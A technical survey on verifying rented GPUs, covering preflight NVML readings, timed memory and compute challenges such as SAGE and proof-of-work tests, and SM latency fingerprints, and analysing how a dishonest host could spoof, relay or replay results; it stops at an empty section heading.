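A preflight record is a set of readings that the tenant takes just before a job starts and compares with expected values. The example below is for a job billed as one H100 SXM. The memory sizes come from the Modal engineer's table, except the one for the slice, the smallest MIG instance of an 80 GB H100. Compute capability is NVIDIA's version number for the features of a chip generation.

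| Reading | Expected | Tolerance | If it is an H200 | If it is a 40 GB A100 | If it is a slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3 | None | Names an H200 | Names an A100 | Names a MIG instance |
| Total memory | 81,559 MiB | ±100 MiB | 143,771 MiB | 40,960 MiB | About 10 GB |
| SMs | 132 | None | 132 | 108 | Fewer than 20 |
| Compute capability | 9.0 | None | 9.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
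| MIG mode | Disabled | None | Disabled | Disabled | Enabled |
| Verdict | One H100 SXM | | Wrong class | Wrong class | Part of a card |

The H200 column shows the same SM count and compute capability as an H100 SXM. NVML's core count is also the same, at 16,896, because both cards have 132 SMs with 128 ordinary arithmetic cores each. A script that checked only these values would pass every H200 as an H100. Total memory distinguishes them, because the H200 has 76% more.

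A software memory limit could remove that difference. A provider might set one for a good reason, so that programs written for 80 GB behave the same on both cards. An honest host would still report the product name and PCI codes of an H200. If the host were dishonest, the tenant would have to measure the card's speed.

The memory tolerance has to be narrower than the 361 MiB difference between the H100 and the 80 GB A100. A tolerance of 1% is too wide, because 1% of the H100's 81,559 MiB is 816 MiB. With a tolerance of 100 MiB, total memory is enough to distinguish the two cards. An H100 that reports slightly less memory than expected may have a memory fault, so the tenant should ask for a reset or another card before accusing anyone.

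Free memory needs a wider margin because the amount of reserved memory varies between clouds. With 564 MiB reserved, an idle H100 has about 80,995 MiB free. Requiring at least 80,500 MiB free leaves some room for the driver and would still detect another tenant's model.

The rest of the record covers the individual card and its state. The enforced power limit should equal the default, and the driver version should match that of any earlier run used for comparison. The UUID has no expected value on a first rental, so the tenant writes it down and checks it again at the end. Modal suggests that its customers confirm they have the SXM version of the H100 by looking at its power draw in nvidia-smi. This only works while the card is busy.

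The right response to a failed check depends on the evaluation. A tenant who finds an H200 can still run an accuracy test and name the H200 in the results, but should stop a speed test and request the H100 explicitly. If a slice was billed as a whole card, the tenant should stop either test. A passing record shows that the host's software reports an H100 in the expected state. The tenant should keep the record with the result so that others can check it.

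The record can fail to show that a GPU is shared. If a host lets two containers take turns on one undivided H100, the name, total memory and MIG mode are all correct. Free memory reveals the other tenant only if its program is loaded when the reading is taken.

### Driver state during the run

A genuine H100 can pass every identity check and still give a misleading result if its power limit is low, its driver release is different, or the libraries that do the arithmetic have changed. NVML doesn't cover those libraries. Detecting these faults requires separate readings, and readings taken before the job often don't reflect conditions during it.

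Clock speed and PCIe link speed reflect the test conditions only when they are read under load. An idle GPU lowers its clocks to save power, so a reading taken before the test will usually be far below the working speed. The PCIe link may also drop to a slower setting when idle.

Idle clocks can distort the evaluation itself. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) timed small GPU programs written by language models. Their own timing loop paused between trials, which let the clocks fall. The programs then ran so slowly that the researchers withdrew a speed-up that later proved real. Checking the card's identity would not have found the problem, because the card was the right one throughout. The paper lists the GPU model and the versions of CUDA and the main software libraries, which is more than many do, but it doesn't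 list the driver version or power limit.

Settings can also change unintentionally between the check and the run. On Linux, the driver unloads when no program is using the GPU, unless the administrator has turned on persistence mode. According to NVIDIA, the power limit for a module, which combines a GPU with other components such as a processor, returns to its default when the driver unloads. On the H100's generation, a fixed memory clock takes effect only when the GPU next starts up. A tenant who checks the card and starts the job later may therefore run it on a different configuration. Keeping one program connected to the GPU from the check to the end of the job avoids this.

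The simplest way to watch a run is to have nvidia-smi repeat its readings, at an interval of seconds or milliseconds, and save them to a file. Such a log can miss a short slowdown between two readings. Counters do better. For each main slowdown reason, the driver counts the microseconds during which that reason has held the clocks down. If the counter reads *c*₀ at the start of a run and *c*₁ at the end, and the run lasts *t* microseconds, the fraction of the time affected is

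(*c*₁ − *c*₀) / *t*.

Suppose an evaluation takes three hours, or 1.08 × 10¹⁰ microseconds, and the counter for the software power cap rises by 5.4 × 10⁹. The power limit then held the card back for half of the run. Heavy work can bring a card to its normal limit, so this alone doesn't mean something is wrong. But if the fraction were near zero in a second run of the same job, the difference in capping would explain a difference in speed between the two.

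NVML also counts the energy, in millijoules, that the GPU has used since the driver last loaded. A rise of 6.48 × 10⁹ millijoules over the same three hours means an average of 600 watts. The counter can only go up while the driver stays loaded, so if it is lower at the end than at the start, either the driver has restarted or the two readings come from different cards. Checking the UUID again should show which.

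A host that can falsify the preflight record can falsify these logs by the same means, but it has to keep more values consistent. The reported clocks, power, temperature and energy must all fit a job whose timing the tenant controls, and the tenant can compare them with how quickly the job runs.

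## Tests of memory and speed by timed computation

Timed tests rely on the chip's speed and memory size, physical limits that a host cannot change by forging readings. The verifier sends a task that only the claimed hardware can finish quickly, then checks the answer and the time it took. The task includes a nonce, so the host cannot prepare the answer in advance.

Let *t*₀ be the time at which the verifier sends the challenge, *t*₁ the time at which the answer arrives, and *d* the network delay there and back. The verifier accepts the hardware if the answer is correct and

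(*t*₁ − *t*₀) − *d* ≤ *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold taken from genuine chips.

The host must not control the clock that times the test. A test program in a rented container gets the time from the host's kernel, so a dishonest host could make a slow card look fast by slowing the clock. The tenant should time the test from its own machine or from a protected part of the host's processor.

The host can also influence *d*. If the tenant estimates the delay by sending short messages and the host holds back each reply for, say, 50 ms, the tenant will subtract 50 ms too much from the time measured in the real test. It is safer to subtract nothing and make the task so long that the network delay hardly matters.

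The verifier can check the answer without a second H100 because it chooses the nonce and can compute the correct answer on slower hardware before sending the challenge. Some tasks also have a mathematical shortcut that lets the verifier check an answer with much less computation than it takes to produce one.

### Setting the threshold

Verifiers usually set *τ* by running the task many times on a genuine chip and allowing for the spread. In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023) timed a task 100 times on an A100 and set the threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. They estimate that a genuine chip fails about 0.5% of the time, in which case the verifier repeats the test.

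Their task took 494 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 ms, so the threshold was less than half a percent above the mean. A threshold that tight works only for the card on which it was set. A verifier that knows only the GPU model has to allow for the 14% spread that Golden and colleagues measured, but the test can still detect larger differences, such as that between the NVL and SXM versions of the H100.

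A failed test shows that the answer came late, but not whether the card is a cheaper model or has overheated. The difference hardly matters for a speed evaluation, because the tenant should reject the machine in either case.

### A worked memory test

Memory size is the easiest property to test by timing, because a card that lacks memory has to get the missing data from somewhere slower. Suppose a tenant has rented an 80 GB H100 and fills 75 GB of its memory with random data. Later, the tenant sends a nonce and asks for a result that depends on the nonce and on every byte of the data. The H100 reads its memory at 3.35 TB per second, so one pass takes

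75 GB / 3,350 GB/s ≈ 22 ms.

A 40 GB card has to keep at least 35 GB elsewhere, such as in the server's main memory. Over a link that carries 64 GB per second, fetching that part takes

35 GB / 64 GB/s ≈ 0.55 s,

or about 24 times as long as the whole test on the H100. The 64 GB/s figure is the speed of the H100's own PCIe connection in each direction. The 40 GB A100 has an older connection with half that speed, so it would do even worse.

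A host could fetch the missing data faster from a second A100 over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, which carries about 300 GB per second in each direction on an A100. The fetch would take 0.12 s, which is still five times too long, but variation in network delay could obscure a gap that small. Making many passes over the data before returning one answer solves this, because the network delay then counts only once. The table gives the times at the full rated speed of each memory or link, counting only the missing data for the 40 GB cards.

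| Where the data is | One pass | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| H200 memory | 16 ms | 1.6 s |
| H100 memory | 22 ms | 2.2 s |
| 80 GB A100 memory | 37 ms | 3.7 s |
| 40 GB A100, the rest in a second card over NVLink | 117 ms | 12 s |
| 40 GB A100, the rest in main memory at 64 GB/s | 547 ms | 55 s |

With 100 passes and a threshold of about 2.6 s, the test accepts the H200 and rejects every A100 arrangement in the table, including the 80 GB card, which can hold all the data.

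A cleverer host would leave the data where it is and divide the work. Two 40 GB A100s could each process half the data in their own memory at about 1.56 TB per second, which takes 24 ms, and then combine the results. To prevent this, the task can make each memory address depend on the result of the previous step, so the calculation has to keep switching between the cards. A host that runs thousands of such calculations at once could hide some of the delay, but it would be using two data-centre cards to imitate one, which may not save it money.

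The other way to cheat is to recompute the missing data instead of storing it. If the tenant sends a short seed and lets the GPU expand it into 75 GB, a smaller card can keep the seed and regenerate any part on demand. Let *D* be the amount of test data, *m* the card's memory, *B* the speed of its link to outside memory and *G* the rate at which it can regenerate data. Using both methods at once, the card needs at least

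(*D* − *m*) / (*B* + *G*)

to supply the missing part. A simple random-number generator on a GPU can produce hundreds of gigabytes per second. With *G* = 500 GB/s and the 64 GB/s link, the delay falls from 0.55 s to about 0.06 s.

The tenant can prevent this by generating the data with a secret key and sending only the output. Without the key, the host can neither regenerate nor compress the data. But uploading 75 GB takes a minute at 10 gigabits per second and ten minutes at 1 gigabit per second.

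### Four tests for an untrusted machine

Monfared and colleagues built and measured a test of this kind, along with three tests of computing speed, to let an outside party, such as a regulator, tell whether a GPU is busy with work its owner has not declared. They consider four settings. In the hardest, which is the position of an ordinary tenant, neither the server nor the GPU is trustworthy. In another, the GPU is untrusted, but a protected enclave on the server's processor can create the nonces and log the answers. In a third, the server is trustworthy but the GPU is untrusted. In the fourth, the server and GPU both run in the manufacturer's confidential-computing mode.

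In the **proof-of-work** test, which resembles cryptocurrency mining, the GPU has to find an input *x* whose hash (a scrambled, fixed-length summary) falls below a target. It can only do this by trial and error, and each attempt has a small probability *p* of success. A chip that makes *R* attempts per second needs 1/(*Rp*) seconds on average. The hash function, Argon2id, uses about a megabyte of memory per attempt, which favours hardware with fast memory.

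Luck makes single puzzles nearly useless for measuring speed, because the standard deviation of the solving time is as large as its mean. The verifier has to add up the times of *n* puzzles. Let *λ* be the lowest acceptable rate in puzzles per second, *t* the network delay per puzzle, and *α* the accepted risk of rejecting a card that just meets the minimum. Monfared and colleagues accept the card if the total time is at most

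χ²(2*n*, 1 − *α*) / (2*λ*) + *nt*

where χ² is a value from a standard statistical table. For 20 puzzles and *α* = 5% that value is 55.8, so the limit without network delay is 27.9/*λ*, compared with an expected total of 20/*λ*. This leaves 39% of slack, and a card with only 72% of the required speed would pass about half the time. With 1,000 puzzles the slack shrinks to about 5%. The paper also gives a simpler rule, which compares the average time with 1/*λ* and leaves no slack at all. Applied to these puzzles, it would reject a card that just meets the minimum nearly half the time.

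The **sequential-delay** test removes the luck. The GPU starts from a number *g* and squares it *T* times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *N*:

*y* = *g*^(2^*T*) mod *N*.

Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot speed up a single chain. Anyone who knows the prime factors of *N* can take a shortcut, so these must stay secret. To let the verifier check *y* quickly, the GPU also returns *π* = *g*^*k* mod *N*, where *k* is the whole-number part of 2^*T*/*q* and *q* is a prime derived from a hash. The verifier confirms that *π*^*q* · *g*^*r* equals *y* mod *N*, where *r* is the remainder of 2^*T* divided by *q*. A correct *y* passes because 2^*T* = *kq* + *r*. A single chain would run well on an ordinary processor, so the test runs hundreds of chains in parallel to make a GPU worthwhile.

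The **matrix-multiplication** test uses the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in language models. The GPU multiplies two pseudo-random matrices *A* and *B*, each with 32,768 rows and columns, and returns the product *C*. In each round of checking, the verifier picks a random vector *v* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*. A wrong product passes one round with a probability of at most 1/2, so it passes all five rounds used in the experiments with a probability of at most 1/32.

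This check needs about 2,200 times less arithmetic than the multiplication, but the verifier has to be close to the GPU. At the speed Belotti and Chang measured for an H100 SXM, one multiplication takes about 0.1 s, while sending the product over a 10-gigabit connection takes 3.4 s, because it has over a billion entries, or 4.3 GB at four bytes each. Rounding also prevents the two sides of the comparison from matching exactly, so Monfared and colleagues suggest allowing a small tolerance or using whole-number arithmetic. With a generous tolerance, the check might accept a product that the GPU calculated in a coarser, faster number format.

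The **memory-residency** test places a large block of random data in the GPU's HBM and challenges the GPU at random moments, up to two minutes apart in the experiments. To answer each challenge, the GPU must hash the stored data with a new nonce. The method can also mix in a pattern of rounding errors typical of the GPU model, another arithmetic fingerprint.

| Test | Part of the GPU under load | GPU | Result |
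|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-work | Memory and ordinary arithmetic units | T4 | Solving times varied widely and rose when a language model ran on the same GPU |
| Sequential delay | Ordinary arithmetic units | T4 | Times varied little and grew almost in proportion to the number of squarings |
| Matrix multiplication | Tensor cores | H100 | Larger language models on the same GPU caused longer delays |
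| Memory residency | HBM | H100 | Answers took over 350 ms longer when 60 GB of test data was in main memory |

The memory test gave the clearest result. In 550 measurements, response times for data in HBM and data in main memory were easy to tell apart. Running a 72-billion-parameter language model on the same card pushed some of the test data out of HBM and visibly slowed the responses. The size of the gap is a little puzzling, because fetching all 60 GB over a 64 GB/s link should take 0.94 s. If the gap was close to 350 ms, the test probably read only about a third of the data, so a cheat could keep less of it in HBM than the test's nominal size suggests.

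Slowdowns caused by other programs show a tenant that the GPU is shared, which a preflight record can miss. The other programs have to be busy during the test, however, or the times will look normal.

Over ten minutes, the three computing tests used extra power and memory and slowed a language model on the same GPU. The memory test hardly affected power or speed, but it reserved 60 GB, leaving about 20 GB on an 80 GB card for the model under evaluation. A tenant with a large model would have to run the test before and after the evaluation, and the host could swap cards in between.

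Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage" rather than proofs. They leave formal thresholds for particular GPUs to future work, and they don't report how often the tests wrongly accept or reject a machine. Their experiments detect competing programs and misplaced data, but none includes one GPU model posing as another, which is the case an evaluator needs to detect.

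### SAGE and the cost of checking code

The earlier SAGE instead checks whether the GPU is running the code the tenant sent. Its verifier is a program in an SGX enclave, a region of memory that an Intel processor protects from the rest of the server's software. The enclave first proves its identity to the remote tenant. Because the enclave is in the same server as the GPU, with a delay of about 500 nanoseconds over PCIe, it can time the GPU far more precisely than a tenant on the internet could.

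The enclave loads a checksum function onto the GPU and sends each SM a fresh challenge. The function reads its own code in an unpredictable order and combines what it reads with shifts and additions. If an attacker has changed the code, the checksum comes out wrong. The attacker could redirect each read to a clean copy, but the extra instructions take time.

The delay is detectable only if the honest function leaves none of the GPU's resources idle. The function therefore occupies all 108 streaming multiprocessors of the A100 and uses the maximum number of registers (the fastest storage on the chip) per thread. An attacker who needs more registers has to use shared memory, which takes 30 clock cycles to reach instead of 4. Ordinary compiled code would have left too much capacity unused, so Ivanov and colleagues wrote a tool that generates the GPU's machine code directly. The resulting code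 ran about 230% faster than the compiler's.

If the checksum is correct and on time, the enclave and the GPU establish a shared secret key, and the GPU then accepts only commands authenticated with that key. The checksum function starts the tenant's program itself, so an attacker cannot insert another program first.

In the main experiment, the function repeated a loop of 428 instructions 100,000 times. It used 99% of the GPU's peak capacity and took 0.4941 s on average, against a threshold of 0.4964 s. Ivanov and colleagues then added one instruction that does nothing. The shortest time rose to 0.4966 s, so even this change was detectable, though the time was only 0.2 ms above the threshold.

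The enclave has to compute the same checksum to check the GPU's answer. Work that took the GPU half a second took 21.6 s on an AMD server processor and 102 s on the Intel one. Running the tenant's program through SAGE afterwards added less than 5% to the running time of tasks that took more than about 14 ms. Shorter tasks, which language models launch in large numbers, slow down proportionally more because each launch adds a largely fixed delay. SAGE also doesn't yet support libraries such as TensorFlow that divide their work between processor and GPU, so most evaluations could not run on it unchanged.

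The version that detected a single instruction lacked SAGE's defence against an attacker who runs an altered function while computing the checksum over an intact copy elsewhere in memory. That defence is code that rewrites itself as it runs, but on the A100 the rewriting reduced GPU utilisation to 75% of its peak, which leaves room for an attacker's instructions. An extra inner loop restored full utilisation but raised the enclave's checking time to between 8 and 39 minutes, which Ivanov and colleagues consider impractical. They think NVIDIA could solve the problem because it knows the chip details they had to work out themselves.

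SAGE's more serious limit for an evaluator is that it assumes the verifier already knows the GPU's model, core count, memory and clock speed. Ivanov and colleagues justify this by supposing that the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware, and that the attacker is remote and can change only software. An earlier version of the paper, by Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), allowed the attacker physical access to the server, but ruled out attacks on the GPU chip itself. It also took the hardware configuration as known and assumed that the test runs on the fastest GPU present. SAGE can therefore show that nobody has tampered with the code on a known A100, but it can't show that an unknown card is an A100.

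### Later work

Two later projects took up parts of SAGE's problem, neither of them for rented GPUs. Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, supplied the mathematical basis that SAGE lacked. SAGE's authors believed their function was close to the fastest possible but could not prove it. Doku and Dinda use a checksum in the form of a polynomial, for which earlier theory gives a minimum amount of work in a model of an ordinary processor. Any hidden program has to move out of fast memory during the check and back in again. If it occupies *S* bytes, the slower memory carries *B* bytes per second and the check makes *P* passes, the total delay is at least

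*P* × *S* / *B*.

On a small ARM board, 500 passes over 192 KB of fast memory took about 10 s and exposed a hidden program just one instruction long.

Precise timing required a separate microcontroller as the verifier, connected by a direct cable, and a baseline from a trusted reference device. The method also needs a fixed processor clock and idle peripherals, and overheating alone could shift the result by tens of milliseconds. A GPU in a busy rented server meets none of these conditions. The method assumes that the attacker cannot change the hardware, but a dishonest host can.

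Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, point out that SAGE checks a GPU program only when it is loaded. They reproduced an attack in which faulty input overwrites a return address in the GPU's memory and diverts an intact program to other instructions. WarpGuard detects this by recording the program's path through its code and comparing it with the permitted paths. It is designed to protect a robot's owner from an intruder, and it trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's CUDA software. A dishonest host may control all three, so WarpGuard does not protect a tenant from such a host.

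### A check in commercial use

Chutes, a platform that runs models on GPUs supplied by anonymous owners, tests live hardware with a timed computation that its security documentation calls "Proof of Consecutive VRAM Work". The code for the test is not public, so this description relies on the company's own account. The GPU performs a series of matrix multiplications, each following on from the last, and returns only diagonal slices of the matrices because the full results would take too long to send. The company says that the time taken and the pattern of memory access reveal the GPU's speed and available memory, and prevent owners from claiming a more powerful card than they have.

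The design is broadly sensible. With a single multiplication, returning only a slice would be risky, because a cheater could compute just the diagonal of the product, which takes far less work than the whole. In a chain, each earlier product is needed in full, so cheating saves at most the work of the last step. A longer chain is safer because that step is a smaller share of the total work.

Chutes's choice of software may be a weakness. It uses OpenCL and the clBLAS library because they work on both NVIDIA and AMD cards. Such general-purpose code doesn't normally use tensor cores, so even a genuine H100 will run the test well below its best speed. A host with a cheaper card could replace the test code with a version tuned for that card and might match the H100's time. SAGE's 230% gain over compiled code shows how much tuning can help. Chutes does inspect the files and code on its suppliers'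 machines, which makes the replacement harder.

Chutes also derives an encryption key from the GPU's UUID and a random challenge, and says this ties the connection to the verified hardware. Since the card's owner can copy the UUID to another machine, the key adds little protection against the owner unless other software keeps part of the calculation hidden. Chutes gives no thresholds, error rates or test results for the check, so an outsider can't tell how often it catches a weaker card.

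### Waiting and relaying

A timed test can set a minimum for the speed and memory of the hardware that produced the answer, wherever that hardware is, but it can't set a maximum. An H200 can finish the 100-pass memory test in 1.6 s, wait another 0.6 s, and reply exactly when an H100 would. It is just as easy to hide extra memory by leaving it unused.

A host can also relay the challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere. Let *T* be the time an ordinary H100 needs, *f* how many times faster the distant chip is, and *δ* the extra network delay. The relay succeeds if

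*T* / *f* + *δ* ≤ *τ*.

If the distant chip is another H100, then *f* = 1 and the relay goes undetected only if its delay fits within the slack *τ* − *T*. In the 100-pass memory test the slack is over 0.3 s, enough for a round trip across an ocean. The repetition that protects an honest host from network noise therefore also helps a dishonest one to relay. Ivanov and colleagues propose shortening the task until the slack is less than the network delay, which is feasible for an enclave beside the GPU but not for a tenant on the internet. A faster distant chip leaves more time for the relay. If it needs 20% less time, it finishes a half-second task 100 ms early, and a relay within one building takes less than a millisecond.

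The tenant can't reliably locate the answering chip from the delay either, because an adversary can evade such methods, as Alpay and Alpay note. Monfared and colleagues accept relays to another GPU of the same type, which is reasonable when the question is how much computing took place. Such relays aren't acceptable for an evaluation, because the test could run on a distant H100 while the evaluated model runs on the cheap card.

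Memory tests limit how many machines one genuine card can stand in for. An 80 GB H100 can hold only one tenant's 75 GB of data, so a host with fifty cheap cards and one H100 fails if all fifty tenants run the test at the same time. A marketplace that checks all its suppliers can arrange simultaneous tests, but a single tenant can't.

A tenant who suspects only an honest mistake can assume that nobody is delaying or relaying the answers. The test should then have a minimum time as well as a maximum, since a reply in 1.6 s instead of 2.2 s reveals an unannounced H200. A tenant whose provider may be dishonest should worry about relays.

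The operator of a leaderboard has to worry that a company will deliberately slow down a faster GPU to pass it off as a slower one. The company could declare an H100, run the benchmark on an H200 and lower the clock speed only for the few seconds of the hardware test.

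## Recognising a chip from its timing and its arithmetic

A host can slow a fast chip down or leave part of its memory unused, so the total time of a test is weak evidence of which chip did the work. A fingerprint is a finer pattern in a chip's timing or arithmetic that distinguishes its model, or even the individual chip, from others. Timing patterns come from the chip's layout and small manufacturing differences, while arithmetic patterns come from how its circuits round numbers. A tenant can measure both with an ordinary program, without administrator rights or a signing key inside the chip.

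### Memory delays and the class of chip

On a large GPU, some SMs reach a given piece of data faster than others. The L2 cache, which all SMs share, sits between the SMs and the HBM and is smaller and faster than the HBM. On the A100, H100, H200 and B200, this cache has two partitions, each close to some of the SMs and some of the HBM. Data that belongs to the far partition takes longer to reach an SM.

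Alpay and Alpay wrote a program that maps these delays. It puts one working thread on every SM, and each thread reads its SM's number from a hardware register. The threads take turns, so only one uses the memory at a time. On its turn, a thread reads one memory location repeatedly, starting each read only after the previous one has finished, and counts the clock cycles. It does this for 64 locations spread over most of the HBM. On an H200, this produces a table of 132 × 64 = 8,448 average delays.

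A standard method from graph theory then divides the SMs into two groups with contrasting delays. If the chip has two partitions, a location near one group is far from the other, so the correlation between the groups' delays is close to −1. On a chip with a single partition, the correlation is close to 0.

| GPU | SMs | Split | Correlation between groups | Extra delay for far memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
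| V100 | 80 | None | 0.00 | None |
| H200 | 132 | 66/66 | −0.95 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | 74/74 | −0.76 | 30 cycles |

The B200 consists of two chips in one package. An SM needs 278 cycles on average to reach memory on its own side and 308 cycles to reach the other side, a difference of 15.5 nanoseconds.

SM counts are already enough to tell these three cards apart. Detecting an H200 in place of an H100 is harder, since both can have 132 SMs. *DGNA* (Liu, Chen and Carlson, 2026) found that the H100's SMs are also evenly divided between two partitions. The split therefore cannot reveal this substitution, and the tenant has to rely on memory size and speed.

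A genuine H200 may not have its working SMs split evenly between its two partitions either. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* that NVIDIA makes the H200 from a chip with 144 SMs and disables 12 of them, depending on where each chip has defects. On one H200 they found 68 working SMs in one partition, which leaves 64 in the other. A verifier that insisted on 66/66 would reject this card. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026) reports a split of 42 and 36 on an H20, a relative of the H100 with fewer working SMs.

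The extra delay for far memory is no better at distinguishing these related chips. The table gives the delays in cycles for reads that reach HBM.

| GPU | Near | Far | Difference | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 385 | 546 | 161 | Liu and colleagues |
| H100 | 554 | 728 | 174 | Liu and colleagues |
| H20 | 530–570 | 700–750 | about 170 | *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* |
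| H200 | 490 | 655 | 165 | Fan and colleagues |
| B200 | 552 | 920 | 368 | Fan and colleagues |

These differences are five to twelve times larger than the roughly 30 cycles that Alpay and Alpay found on the H200 and B200, probably because the programs read memory in different ways. Liu and colleagues found that when an SM reads far data, the near partition keeps a copy. Repeated reads of one location could therefore become faster, although Alpay and Alpay's program is written to bypass the GPU's caches. Whatever the reason, a verifier can't use reference values from one program to check measurements from another.

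A fingerprint is only useful if it stays the same when the card is hot and under heavy load. Alpay and Alpay ran an RTX 5090, a gaming card, at full load for six hours and measured its map 358 times, about once a minute. The card's median temperature was 62 °C and its median power draw was 384 watts. Each SM's delay typically varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average, and every map had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first. On a second card, an RTX PRO 6000, the map was equally stable whether the load filled 60, 80 or 90 GiB of memory.

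### From the class to the individual chip

Alpay and Alpay also claim that the map identifies a physical chip. They took the maps of the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 and removed each SM's average delay and overall spread, leaving only the shape of its row. A classifier then assigned each of the 358 rows to a card by finding the most similar other row, and it made no mistakes.

This result compares two different models, the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000, so it doesn't show that the method can tell apart two cards of the same model. The RTX 5090 has 170 SMs and a 96 MiB cache, while the RTX PRO 6000 has 188 SMs and a 128 MiB cache, so a tenant could distinguish them by counting SMs. Different products also spread data over the cache in different ways, which would make all the rows from one card resemble each other. Alpay and Alpay concede that separating cards of the same model rests on earlier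 work.

The best-known earlier work, *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022), concerned web privacy. It examined whether a website could recognise a visitor's computer among others with identical hardware and software. A web page cannot address the GPU's compute units directly, so the researchers' page draws a few points and gives one of them a slow calculation. The drawing takes as long as the unit that received that point needs to finish the calculation. Repeating this with other points produces a list of times that reflects small speed differences between the units.

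In laboratory tests, a classifier identified the right machine among ten identical PCs with NVIDIA GTX 1650 cards 95.8% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Among 23 PCs with an older Intel GPU, it was right 63.7% of the time, against 4.3% for guessing. Laor and colleagues then swapped the processors, which contained the GPUs, between two computers, and the classifier's identifications moved with the processors.

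*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) compares L2 delays across the streaming multiprocessors (SMs) of two L40 data-centre cards. The cards' average delays were nearly the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their maps of delay by SM had a correlation of only 0.63. After allowing for the difference in averages, the delay of the same-numbered SM typically differed by about 12 cycles between the cards, while repeated measurements on one card differed by 0.006 cycles. A classifier told the two cards apart every time.

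Comparing two cards can show that chips of the same model may differ, but not how often two chips look alike. The cards also ran different driver versions, which might explain some of the difference. Alpay and Başaran suspect that part of the pattern comes from which SMs are disabled, since an L40 uses 142 of the 144 on its chip. If NVIDIA disables SMs in neighbouring pairs, as it does on the H200, there are only 72 possible pairs to disable on an L40, too few to identify one card among thousands.

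The same problem appears in a larger set of cards. Fan and colleagues counted the working SMs in each of the chip's eight clusters on 28 H200s. In 23 of the 28, six clusters had 16 SMs and two had 18. Two H200s picked at random from this set would have the same cluster sizes about two times in three. Identifying an individual chip therefore requires the fine timing as well as the coarse layout.

### Copying a map

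A card's map is a good fingerprint because it is stable, but this also makes it easy to replay. If a tenant records the map of a genuine card and asks for it again a month later, the host could have moved the job to a cheaper card and return a saved copy of the old map. The H200's 8,448 delays take up about 34 kilobytes at four bytes each, and adding random noise of 0.09 cycles would make each copy look like a new measurement.

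Alpay and Alpay list replayed evidence among the host's possible tricks. They argue that a stand-in machine cannot reproduce the map of the enrolled card, whose fingerprint the verifier has on record. That holds if the stand-in reports its own measurements, but a stand-in that has the stored numbers could return those instead. In a container, the host's driver loads the tenant's program onto the GPU, so a dishonest host could recognise the mapping program and replace it with its own program. This takes more skill than changing a name in NVML, but no special hardware.

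Choosing the memory locations at random for each test would help less than one might expect, because the delays follow a simple rule. Alpay and Başaran found that on the L40

*L* = *μ* + *a* + *b*

explains 87% of the variation, where *μ* is the overall average, *a* depends only on the SM and *b* only on the location. Adding one term that multiplies a second SM value by a second location value raises this to 98%. For 142 SMs and 256 locations, a host could thus calculate good approximations to 36,352 delays from about 800 stored numbers.

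Alpay and Alpay put their measurements in a certificate, which seems to protect against such forgery. The mapping program reduces its readings to a summary *S* of counts, averages and spreads. The certificate contains the rule for reaching a verdict and hashes of *S*, the source code, the settings and the raw data. A verifier without a GPU hashes *S*, compares the result with the hash in the certificate, and applies the rule to *S*.

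Matching hashes show that nobody has changed the summary since the certificate was made, but not that a GPU produced the numbers. The certificate has no signature made with a secret key and no nonce from the verifier, so anyone can invent a summary, hash it and obtain a certificate that passes. The hash of the source code identifies a program but doesn't show that the program ran. Alpay and Alpay say that the certificate proves only that the evidence is consistent.

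The certificate is useful even when nobody is cheating. If a researcher publishes it with a benchmark result, readers can check the measurements later, and an accidental change of card between two runs would show up in the maps.

### A race that changes with every challenge

The fingerprint has to depend on a nonce so that nobody can reply with stored answers. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) built such a test by making the SMs race each other. They aim to check where a chip is by timing its replies to servers in known places, and the fingerprint is meant to show that the reply came from the expected chip rather than a decoy. They prefer a fingerprint to a key stored on the chip because someone with physical access might extract the key.

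In each round, one thread on every SM waits for a short pseudo-random time, then reads a shared counter and adds 1 to it in a single indivisible hardware operation. No two SMs get the same value, so each SM's value gives its place in the order of arrival. That order depends on the waiting times and on tiny differences between chips. After many rounds, the program joins the values from all SMs into one list.

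The nonce is a seed, a number that sets the waiting times and which thread runs on each SM, so every new seed produces a different race. In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, lists from different seeds were clearly different.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s on the marketplace Vast.ai and ran the race ten times on each with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. One run takes about 2.9 seconds. They compare two lists *x* and *y* by adding up the differences between their entries:

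*D* = |*x*₁ − *y*₁| + |*x*₂ − *y*₂| + …

Eight of each card's ten runs formed its enrolment record, and the other two tested whether the nearest record belonged to the right card. Matching a single test run identified the right card 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match of the two test runs raised this to 100% (98.5% to 100%).

The intervals are about as wide as expected from 480 independent runs, or 240 independent pairs, but the runs come from only 24 cards. Repeating the race on one card doesn't show how similar other cards are, so the intervals describe further runs on these 24 H200s better than H200s in general.

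More cards also mean more opportunities for a false match. Suppose that each wrong card independently has the same small chance of matching better than the right one. With 23 wrong cards and an error rate of 1.2%, that chance is about 0.05% per card. With 999 wrong cards the error rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 40%.

The real figure may be much lower, because Tee and Happel's errors seem to come from occasional noisy runs rather than from cards that resemble each other. They expect larger collections to need more runs per card.

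### Matching a known chip and rejecting an unknown one

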